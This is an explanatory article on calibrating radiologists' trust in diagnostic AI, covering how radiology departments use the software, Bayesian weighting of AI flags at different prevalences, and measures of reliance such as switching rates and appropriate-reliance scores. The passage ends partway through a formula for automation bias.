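# Calibrated trust between radiologists and AI systems

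## Calibrated trust and the ways radiologists use AI

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images. Many now read those images with artificial intelligence (AI) software, which may mark a suspicious spot, estimate the chance of a disease or draft part of the report. The software is usually right but sometimes wrong, so the radiologist who signs the report has to decide how much to rely on it for each scan. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for that task and kind of case. A radiologist who trusts the software too much lets its errors into the report, while one who trusts it too little rejects correct findings that an unaided reader might have missed.

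### What the radiologist and the software each do

A scan may be a single X-ray or several hundred cross-sections from computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The radiologist searches the images for anything abnormal, compares them with the patient's earlier scans, weighs the findings against the patient's symptoms and history, and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. Radiologists' average error rate is 3 to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide, according to Knowable Magazine.

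Most AI tools in radiology do one narrow job, such as looking for blood in the brain on a head CT. The simplest output is a flag on a scan in the queue of unread work. The software usually gives each scan a score and flags every scan above a threshold chosen by the maker. Other tools return a probability, an outline around a suspicious region, or a measurement such as the volume of a lung nodule. Vision–language models, which handle images and text together, can draft a report in ordinary sentences.

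Three quantities describe how such a tool performs and where it is at work:

- Sensitivity is the share of scans with the disease that the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of scans without the disease that it leaves unflagged.
- Prevalence is the share of all the scans that have the disease.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. When the prevalence of a disease is low, most scans don't show it, so even a good tool may raise more false alarms than correct flags.

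### Where the software enters the work

In triage, software screens each new scan before anyone reads it and moves suspected emergencies up the queue. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes a hospital that used such software for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The mean time to report scans that showed a clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Simulations on chest X-rays showed larger gains, but in one of them the longest waits could grow without safeguards, presumably because an emergency that the software misses has to wait behind every scan it flags.

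Software can also serve as a second reader. In some breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Ng and colleagues, whose work the review summarises, used more than 280,000 examinations to simulate replacing the second radiologist's reading with the software's result whenever it matched the first radiologist's. A second radiologist read the rest. Screening performance held up, and the number of second human readings fell by as much as 87%. Another programme ran the software after two radiologists had read each scan, and sent the scan to an arbitrator if the software flagged something both had passed. This found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. Ng's arrangement requires much more trust in the software, because an error that the software and the first radiologist share goes unchecked, whereas running the software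 after two human readings can only add another check.

When radiologists use AI as an aid during reading, they see its marks and scores while they are still deciding. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports a study of prostate MRI in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 examinations with and without such help. At the usual cut-off for suspicion, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. These modest gains are averages, so they don't show how often a reader followed a wrong mark or dismissed a right one.

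Report drafting is newer. The review describes an early system that drafted chest X-ray reports, which experts found clinically acceptable under constrained conditions. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted the company's drafting software Breakthrough Device Designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This status speeds up review but does not itself permit sale.

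The last main use is ruling out normal scans so that radiologists can spend their time on the others. In a field study that the review also covers, Zając and colleagues observed and interviewed 18 radiologists at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya. Some of them imagined a system that would send scans with positive findings to senior radiologists and leave juniors to verify the normal ones. Even with that check, a missed disease is unlikely to be found once a scan is labeled "normal".

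The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, found that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in some form. The head of every department responded. The College's summary, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, gives 69% for the year before. In the census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images, 41% to help acquire them, 26% for triage and 11% for drafting reports. A department counts as a user if it runs even one tool, so the 75% figure is a poor guide to how often an individual radiologist uses AI. Among departments that used AI for interpretation, 13% reported less work, 15% reported more, and nearly all the rest reported no change.

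Figures from elsewhere are less complete. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of the 215 Society of Breast Imaging members who answered a survey had put cancer-detection AI into use. Antonopoulos reported in the bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America that 91% of radiologists in one network of 20 centres had used AI tools. Many AI devices have been authorised for radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that the FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices on the agency's list with authorisation dates up to the end of 2025, but notes that authorised devices have not necessarily been adopted.

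### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary for describing how people depend on machines comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories, which Lee and See (2004) brought together in *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is how the person then behaves. A radiologist may adopt the software's output, shift their own judgement partly towards it, or set it aside.

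Trust influences whether radiologists rely on an AI system but doesn't determine it, so observing their behaviour alone can give a wrong impression of their trust. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system, and a person's confidence in their own skill can all intervene along the way. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists at two hospitals, in Amsterdam and Zurich. One said that even an accurate program would go unused if it took ten minutes per scan. Radiologists could then trust the program without relying on it. Conversely, a tired radiologist with forty scans still to read might accept a program's mark despite having little faith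 in it.

An AI system's trustworthiness depends on what it can do, whatever anyone thinks of it, and radiologists often have to judge it from indirect signs. European certification was one factor that raised trust among the radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed. But regulatory approval can leave much about a device unknown. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, and found only three devices with an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Clearance alone is therefore a weak basis for a high level of trust, although the other devices are not necessarily poor, since a tool may have good accuracy data and no outcome data.

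### When trust matches capability

Lee and See graph a person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described a practical check to Knowable Magazine. If a radiologist accepts the AI result 99 times out of 100, and the tool is known to be 95% accurate, someone goes to talk to that radiologist. In a typical 100 scans, the tool is wrong on five and the radiologist overrules it once, so at least four errors go through. But accepting exactly 95 results wouldn't show that the radiologist's trust was well calibrated, because they might have rejected five correct results and accepted all five errors. Lee and See add two further properties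 to deal with cases like this, where trust matches accuracy only on average.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor when a person trusts systems of very different quality about equally. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an experiment in which 30 radiologists and trainees read 120 chest X-rays, half of them with malignant nodules. The readers were more inclined to accept suggestions when the AI model was highly accurate, which suggests that their trust had at least some resolution.

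Specificity here means that trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment, rather than evenly to the whole. It is unrelated to the diagnostic measure of the same name. Lee and See call it functional specificity when it concerns the parts. A prostate MRI tool may score the prostate very well but not assess the rectum a few centimetres away. A rectal cancer that happens to appear on a prostate scan is the sort of finding that the radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich expected task-specific AI to overlook. A radiologist whose trust has functional specificity uses the prostate score and searches the rest of the scan as they would without the software.

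Temporal specificity concerns changes from one moment or situation to the next. Kottler's example is a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. If one patient in ten moves and the tool is right 95% of the time overall, it is right on about 98% of the still scans and 70% of those blurred by movement. A radiologist who always expects 95% accuracy is right on average but trusts the tool slightly too little on most scans and far too much on the blurred ones.

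### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, mainly its record of getting things right. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

The interviews by Chupetlovska and colleagues include examples of concerns about performance, process and purpose, although the interviewers used a different scheme. On performance, 17 of the 18 radiologists mentioned accuracy and reliability. Three of them would accept some false alarms if the system caught things a human might miss, and a common example was pulmonary embolism. On process, half mentioned transparency. Most did not want the full technical detail, and several compared AI with an MRI scanner, whose physics a radiologist knows well enough to notice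 when something has gone wrong. Sixteen said that the institution behind a system affected their trust, and they preferred universities and non-commercial bodies to companies. One raised a concern about purpose, wanting development free of commercial bias. The counts show only who mentioned each topic in a small group of radiologists who had all worked with AI before, so they are better evidence of the kinds of reasons radiologists have than of how common each reason is.

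People also infer one ground for trust from another. A good record suggests a sound method, and a known purpose gives some idea of the likely method. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on several grounds tends to be stable, while trust that rests on one is fragile. Radiology's image-analysis tools mostly run on neural networks, which typically don't explain how they arrived at an output. Radiologists therefore rely heavily on a tool's record, and a single glaring error can do disproportionate damage to their trust. The process is even harder to follow when several agents, each a model with its own role, pass results to one another.

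### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. The first is misuse, or over-reliance, in which a person fails to monitor the machine or lets its output bias a decision. For example, software might fail to flag a head CT that shows bleeding in the brain, and a radiologist who has seen it perform well for months might look at the scan less carefully and report it as normal. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence, leads to over-reliance.

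Disuse, or under-reliance, is the neglect of a machine that could help. Parasuraman and Riley commonly trace it to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Kottler described how this happens in radiology. The software marks something that no radiologist would mistake for disease, and the radiologist concludes that it "is not smart" and from then on dismisses its correct marks too.

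Real cases can be hard to classify. A radiologist quoted by the Royal College of Radiologists complained that AI slowed down the reporting of acute strokes, because the radiologist had to check each result, often judged it incorrect, and then had to explain this in the report. This is well-placed distrust of a faulty tool if the software was wrong that often, but disuse if the radiologist was wrong to overrule it. Only later evidence about the patients, such as follow-up scans, could settle which it was.

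Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work alongside the machine. Something similar may happen when AI speeds up scanners and nobody plans for the additional images that radiologists then have to read.

### Calibrated trust and calibrated scores

Engineers call a model well calibrated if its confidence scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the findings it scores at 80% are real. They can test this on scans with known diagnoses, without involving a radiologist. Calibrated trust is a relation between a person and a system, and neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A radiologist who treats every score of 60% as a certainty overtrusts the model, even if its scores are perfectly accurate. Another radiologist who has learned that only half of a model's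 80% findings are real, and discounts them accordingly, has well-calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated model.

Kottler wants AI tools to report a confidence estimate for each scan instead of only a yes or no, since nobody can remember the weak points of a dozen different systems. These estimates would help with blurred scans, where a tool's average performance is misleading, provided that the scores fall when the images are poor. Hospitals also need to check the scores locally, because scores that matched how often the model was right in the hospital where it was tested can be inaccurate in one where the disease is rarer.

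## How much weight an AI finding deserves

If software flags a head CT for bleeding in the brain, how strongly the radiologist should suspect a bleed depends on how likely one was beforehand and on how much more likely the software is to flag a scan with bleeding than one without. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the two. A radiologist who moves further towards the software's output than the theorem warrants is over-relying on it, and one who moves less far is under-relying.

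### What a flag or a clear result means

The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its absence. A 10% chance of bleeding means odds of 1 to 9. The share of all scans that show bleeding and get a flag is the prevalence times the sensitivity. The share that show no bleeding but get a flag anyway is the proportion without bleeding times the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Dividing one share by the other gives the odds of bleeding among flagged scans:

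posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of bleeding before the flag, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, so it measures how many times more likely a flag is with bleeding than without it. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the same formula for diagnostic tests in general.

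In a meta-analysis by Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, commercial bleed-detection software had an average sensitivity of almost exactly 0.90 and an average specificity of almost exactly 0.95. At those values, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If 10% of scans show bleeding, the posterior odds that a flagged scan does are 1/9 × 18 = 2, a probability of 67%. If only 1% do, the odds are 1/99 × 18 = 0.18, a probability of 15%. Among 1,000 scans at that 1% rate, the software flags 9 of the 10 bleeds and about 50 of the other 990 scans, so about 9 of 59 flags are correct.

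The likelihood ratio for a clear result is the share of bleeds the software misses divided by its specificity. Here it is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so a clear result cuts the odds of bleeding to roughly a tenth of what they were. The table adds a prevalence of 38%, which *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports for patients with major trauma. Prevalence among patients with minor trauma in the same study was just under 10%.

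| Scans with bleeding | Chance of bleeding after a flag | Chance after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 38% | 92% | 6% |

Two evaluations show how much the prevalence of bleeding affects the share of AI flags that are real. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covered 61,704 head CTs, of which 2.7% showed bleeding, and only 21.1% of the flags were real. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, found that 74.4% of flags were real at a hospital in Würzburg where the prevalence was 10.6%. The Würzburg software was also more accurate, but at a prevalence of 2.7% only about 40% of its flags would have been real.

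Clear results look more impressive when the condition is rare. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* reports that clear results were correct more than 99.9% of the time for software that looks for unsuspected lung clots on cancer patients' routine scans. The software is sensitive, but the figure is also high because most of those patients had no clot.

### Adding the radiologist's own reading

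Prevalence is the right starting point only for someone who knows nothing else about the patient. A radiologist who has looked at the scan has a better starting point in their own estimate of the probability of bleeding. If that estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying by the flag's likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%. This is correct only if the flag is independent of the radiologist's reading. Among scans without bleeding, the software would have to raise false alarms as often on scans that worry the radiologist as on scans that look clearly normal.

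The software's errors are unlikely to be independent of the radiologist's when both read the same image. Typical false alarms in the Würzburg study came from image artefacts, calcium deposits and tumours surrounded by swelling, some of which could make a radiologist hesitate too. If a radiologist gives each of 100 scans a 20% chance of showing bleeding, and 20 of them do, independent software would flag 18 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80, so 18 of its 22 flags (82%) would be real. If the features that worried the radiologist also trigger the software, it might flag 18 of the 80 instead, and only 18 of its 36 flags (50%) would be real. The likelihood ratio among these scans would then be 0.90 / 0.225 = 4, although it is 18 across all scans.

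Statisticians call this conditional dependence, meaning that the two readings are correlated even among scans where the truth is the same. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since two good readers will often agree because both are right. The radiologist needs the conditional ratio, which compares how often the software flags scans with and without bleeding among those that look alike to the radiologist. Using the overall ratio instead counts the shared evidence twice. The economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) call this mistake signal dependence neglect in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

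Agarwal and colleagues found conditional dependence in an experiment that compared 227 radiologists with the Bayesian standard on chest X-rays. Radiologists who had not seen the AI's output still gave higher probabilities of disease where the AI's probability was higher, both among cases with disease and among cases without it. Their assessments also contained information that the AI's scores lacked, because among cases with similar scores they gave higher probabilities when disease was present. A panel of five specialists decided which cases counted as diseased, and borderline cases that it misclassified could account for some of the apparent dependence.

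How much a second opinion adds can depend heavily on whether it is independent of the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system that each catch 70% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One positive reading makes the disease 6.5% likely. Two independent positive readings make it 83.1% likely, but if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw, the figure stays at 6.5%. A model can also become more accurate by getting better at finding what a radiologist would have found anyway, which may not make it a much better adviser.

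### When AI advice should change a decision

The radiologist also has to decide whether the probability is high enough to act on, for example by recommending another test. Acting helps patients who have the disease and harms some who don't. The action threshold is the probability at which the expected benefit and harm are equal:

threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + benefit of catching the disease)

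*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example from cancer diagnosis in which the benefit of catching the disease is 16 times the harm of a false alarm. The risk threshold is then 1/17, or about 6%. The threshold is lower for diseases that are worse to miss.

AI advice should change a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. With a threshold of 6%, the radiologist who starts at 20% should already act, so a flag makes no difference, whether it raises the probability to 50% or 82%. A clear result could change the decision. In the example with shared evidence, the software leaves 64 of the 100 scans unflagged and 2 of those show bleeding, so a clear result lowers the probability to 3%. Counting the evidence twice matters more for a riskier step, such as reversing a patient's blood-thinning drugs. If the threshold for that were 60%,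 a radiologist who double-counted and reached 82% would go ahead when the correct probability was only 50%.

For any threshold for action, the software's output can change the decision only within a range of starting probabilities. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how to calculate this range from the threshold and the test's likelihood ratios. With a threshold of 6% and ratios of 18 for a flag and 0.105 for a clear result, the range is about 0.3% to 37%. Below it, the probability is too low to act on even after a flag, and above it, the probability is high enough to act on even after a clear result. The range narrows if the software's finding rests partly on evidence already included in the starting probability. If this overlap reduces a flag's ratio to 4, for example, the lower end rises to about 1.5%.

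A false alarm can take up a radiologist's time even when the radiologist dismisses it. In the teleradiology programme, radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on normal scans that the software had flagged and 8 minutes 38 seconds on normal scans that it had not, though the flagged scans may have been harder to read.

### When radiologist and AI can beat either alone

A radiologist and an AI system can do better together than either alone, which is called complementarity, only if they err on different cases. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* attributes many human errors to perception, fatigue or distraction, and many AI errors to unfamiliar kinds of images or missing context, so their errors overlap only partly. In Würzburg, the software found 12 bleeds that the radiologists' reports had missed, and missed 20 itself. But the researchers rechecked only the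 cases where the report and the software disagreed, so a bleed that both had missed could go uncounted.

The radiologist may also have clinical history that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia the likely cause, while its absence makes cancer more likely. The AI model in their experiment used only the image, and was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining its output with the radiologists' estimates raised the score to 0.88, so their estimates still added information. But a statistical formula combined the two, and a radiologist would have to do it by judgement.

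In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove what is required for a radiologist to improve accuracy when choosing between their own answer and the AI's. If the radiologist always accepts the answer when the two agree, the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only if the radiologist's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones. They are more accurate than the unaided radiologist's only if correct switches to the AI's answer outnumber mistaken switches.

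Deciding how much weight to give an AI finding takes more than knowing how confident the radiologist and the AI each are. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that even when both parties' probabilities are well calibrated, no fixed rule for combining them, such as averaging them or following the more confident party, can guarantee to do at least as well as the less accurate party in every setting, unless it in effect always follows the same one. The exception is that the rule can follow the other party when that party is completely certain, with a calibrated probability of 0 or 1. Calibration is not enough because findings that a model scores at 95% may be right 95% of the time overall, but much less often when the radiologist disagrees. To get the guarantee, a hospital needs either independent readings or data on how both parties perform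 on the same cases, which it could collect by following up their disagreements.

### When the AI is the more accurate reader

If the AI is more accurate than the radiologist on a yes-or-no question, it is right in more than half of their disagreements. A radiologist with nothing else to go on should follow it, at least when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. Overriding it requires a reason to think the case is an exception, such as an artefact or an important detail in the patient's history. Campagner and colleagues show that the radiologist and AI together are then more accurate than either alone only if more than half of the overrides are right.

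In one reanalysed study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI, saw the output of a simulated AI system and then gave a final answer. The radiologists were right 76% of the time on their own and 77% after seeing the AI's output, while the AI was right 80% of the time. They kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements and were right in only 202 (46%) of those 440. Always following the AI would have raised their accuracy to 80%, and settling every disagreement correctly would have raised it to about 95%.

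In three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, the final decisions were more accurate than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. The clinicians were initially slightly more accurate than the AI in those three studies, and the AI was more accurate in the other four. In all four, clinicians kept their own answer more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so they corrected it often but in the wrong cases. This points to a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

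Amin and colleagues' model suggests that if AI keeps improving while people keep counting the evidence they share with it twice, the AI alone will eventually do better than a person using it. When the overlap in evidence is high, assistance is never the best arrangement. The result assumes that people don't learn to use the advice better.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Overall accuracy, the share of all scans that the software gets right, is a poor guide to how much weight a finding deserves. In the teleradiology programme it was 91.7%, but software that never flagged anything would have been right on 97.3% of the same scans. Tombach and colleagues ran an early and a later version of their software on 996 scans. Sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 88.3%, but the later version also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.4% and the share of flags that were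 real fell from 78.4% to 67.4%. A radiologist used to the early version should give less weight to the later version's flags and more to its negative results.

Sensitivity and specificity also change with the setting. Alhasan and colleagues list two evaluations of bleed-detection software from the company Aidoc, with specificities of 96% and 97% but sensitivities of 89% and 68%. A flag deserved about the same weight in both, but at a prevalence of 10%, a clear result would leave a 1.3% chance of bleeding in the first and 3.5% in the second. Across commercial systems, sensitivity was about 8 percentage points lower in routine use than in controlled tests. It was 94.8% for bleeding within the brain tissue but 83.5% for subdural bleeding, which collects between the brain and its outer covering. Tombach and colleagues included only scans from their hospital's standard scanner, so their figures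 may not hold for another scanner model.

How much weight an AI finding deserves can depend on the patient. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a large study in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in female and Black patients, so a negative result deserves less weight for them. Whether the radiologist or the software is more accurate can also depend on the type of case. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. A majority of the radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 cases and were right in 76 of them.

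Separate figures for each kind of case would be a better guide, but they require enough cases of each kind. Tombach and colleagues had only seven epidural bleeds among their 996 scans. They left these bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer covering, out of their comparison of how well the two versions identified each type.

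## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers can ask radiologists how much they trust an AI system, record what they do with its output, or compare what they do with the correct diagnosis. Only the last method shows whether radiologists give AI findings the weight they deserve. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. Of these 57, 41 used self-report such as survey ratings, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 used behaviour such as how often clinicians overrode the AI; some used more than one method. Only six used a calibration metric, which compares trust or reliance with whether the AI was correct.

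The review also lists 11 studies in which clinicians' trust appeared to match the AI's competence, but at least five of them must have reached that finding without a calibration metric.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which appeared as a journal article in 2000. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped narrow a long list to 96 words, and 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. In a third experiment, participants judged how similar the words on a shortlist were to one another. Jian and colleagues then grouped the similar words and wrote a statement for each group.

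The finished scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into one score. This treats trust and distrust as opposites. Jian and colleagues thought that was justified because the more closely people linked a word to trust, the less closely others tended to link it to distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But that result is about the meanings of words, and people can have mixed attitudes to a real system.

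*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the scale on 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single dimension fitted the answers poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. A combined score can hide the views of a radiologist who has confidence in a tool but stays on guard against its errors. If this radiologist rates all 12 statements 6, the combined score is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone who marks the midpoint throughout and may have no opinion.

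McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions, but they caution that the negative wording of the distrust statements could have produced the split. Their participants read short descriptions of AI systems that had performed well or badly. A medical diagnosis app averaged 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly, so the scale responds to performance. They also produced a three-statement version about confidence, reliability and trust, which is short enough to repeat during a reading session. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale skews answers towards the positive end, so an average slightly above the midpoint is weak evidence that people trust a system.

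*Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale that divides trust more finely, with 19 statements and separate scores for reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions and trust itself. It also describes a scale for robots on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. Percentages help in studying calibration because they can be compared with actual performance. If software catches 90% of brain bleeds, a radiologist who expects it to catch 98% overtrusts it, but nobody could tell whether a trust score of 5.2 out of 7 is too high.

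### Surveys and interviews of radiologists

Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021 for *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, and 47 replied. Of these, 53% would trust AI assessments of screening mammograms to a high or somewhat high degree, 38% were uncertain, and 9% would trust them to a low or somewhat low degree. The survey did not define trust, so respondents may have interpreted it differently. Nearly half of the respondents had never used AI in their work and could only predict how they would feel about it.

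One respondent trusted AI on easy cases but much less on breast tissue that was harder to assess, a distinction that a single rating can't capture. Trust showed no significant correlation with experience of using AI, but with so few respondents the 95% confidence interval was wide (−0.34 to 0.25), so a modest correlation in either direction is possible. Two-thirds of respondents thought they were competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct, but the survey had no way to check this.

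Högberg and colleagues also asked what information would help radiologists decide how far to trust an assessment. The most popular choice, at 83%, was information about how the system continues to learn during clinical use. About three-quarters wanted to know what in the image had caused the risk score, and 36% wanted information about the underlying code or algorithms.

Interviews give a better picture of people's reasons. All 18 radiologists who spoke to Chupetlovska and colleagues said that a program's running time and the time it saved would affect whether they used it. Seven worried about automation bias or dependence on AI, mostly as a future problem. Interviewees often mixed their experience of current tools with expectations of later ones, so it is hard to tell which system their trust referred to. The interviews produced no trust score, and Chupetlovska and colleagues note that the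 method can't establish the relative importance of the factors.

### What readers do with the advice

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of a radiologist's final answers that match the AI's. It can greatly overstate reliance. If a radiologist and an AI system would independently agree on 80 of 100 scans, the agreement rate is 80% even when the radiologist ignores the AI.

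To measure reliance, researchers record the radiologist's answer before showing the AI's output and again afterwards. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the radiologist changes to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for this rate.

Some experiments don't record readers' answers before they see the AI's advice. For these, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a separate group who didn't, then dividing the actual change by the largest possible change. If 60% of unaided readers get a case right and 80% do so with correct advice, the increase is 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 50%. This rate describes the group and can't identify which readers rely too much or too little.

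When the answers are probabilities, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A radiologist who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and ends at 35% has moved 15 of a possible 60 points, giving a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the radiologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full.

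The formula works badly when the two estimates start close together, and it can't measure the effect of advice that confirms what the radiologist already thought. When two independent readings agree, as in Amin and colleagues' rare-disease example, the radiologist should be more confident than either reading alone warrants. But if both readings give the same probability, the formula divides by zero. Agarwal and colleagues instead estimate separate weights for the AI's information and the radiologist's own.

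### Scoring reliance against the correct answer

Switching is a good thing only when the AI is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore score people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. They leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's, since it is impossible to tell whom the person relied on. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right in each remaining case. The two scores are:

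relative AI reliance = correct switches / cases where the AI was right and the reader was first wrong

relative self-reliance = correct holds / cases where the AI was wrong and the reader was first right

Suppose a radiologist's first answer differs from the AI's on 40 scans. The AI is right on 20 of them, and the radiologist switches to its answer on 14, so relative AI reliance is 14/20 = 0.70. The AI is wrong on the other 20, and the radiologist keeps the first answer on 11, so relative self-reliance is 11/20 = 0.55. Switching therefore corrects 14 errors and introduces 9, a net gain of 5 correct answers. A radiologist who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, with no net gain because switching corrects 20 errors and introduces 20.

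Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately can reveal a trade-off that an average would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

The net gain also depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the radiologist. If it were right on 30 of the 40 scans, the radiologist in the example would on average correct 21 errors and introduce 4.5, for a net gain of 16.5, whereas always switching would gain 20. Selective switching does better than always switching only if the radiologist rejects more bad advice than good. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, nobody can be selective if the AI's errors follow no recognisable pattern, and a low relative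 self-reliance may then be reasonable when the AI is more accurate than the radiologist.

### A single score for medical second opinions

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, combine all of a clinician's cases into one score. They label each case with three digits for the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A correct switch is 011, a correct hold is 101, a mistaken switch is 100 and a mistaken hold is 010. Their score is:

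appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / N

N is the total number of cases, and N011 is the number labelled 011. The arrows restrict the count to cases where every answer was wrong and the clinician's confidence fell, or where every answer was right and it rose.

Cabitza and colleagues applied the score to six simulated second-opinion studies with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. The pooled score was 0.28, and individual studies ranged from 0.17 for heart tracings to 0.39 for spinal X-rays. On their grading scale, a score from 0.2 up to 0.3 is poor and 0.6 or more is excellent.

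When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts towards the score only if the clinician becomes more confident, which is impossible for someone who has already chosen the top of the confidence scale. A score of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that clinicians relied on the AI inappropriately in 72% of cases. In the knee MRI study, which Campagner and colleagues also analysed, the radiologists disagreed with the AI in only 507 of 1,440 readings, so even if they had settled every disagreement correctly, they would have scored only 0.35 before any credit for changes in confidence.

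The paper also measures the two directions of error separately:

automation bias = log of [N100 / (N − N100)] ÷ [N101 / (N − N101)]

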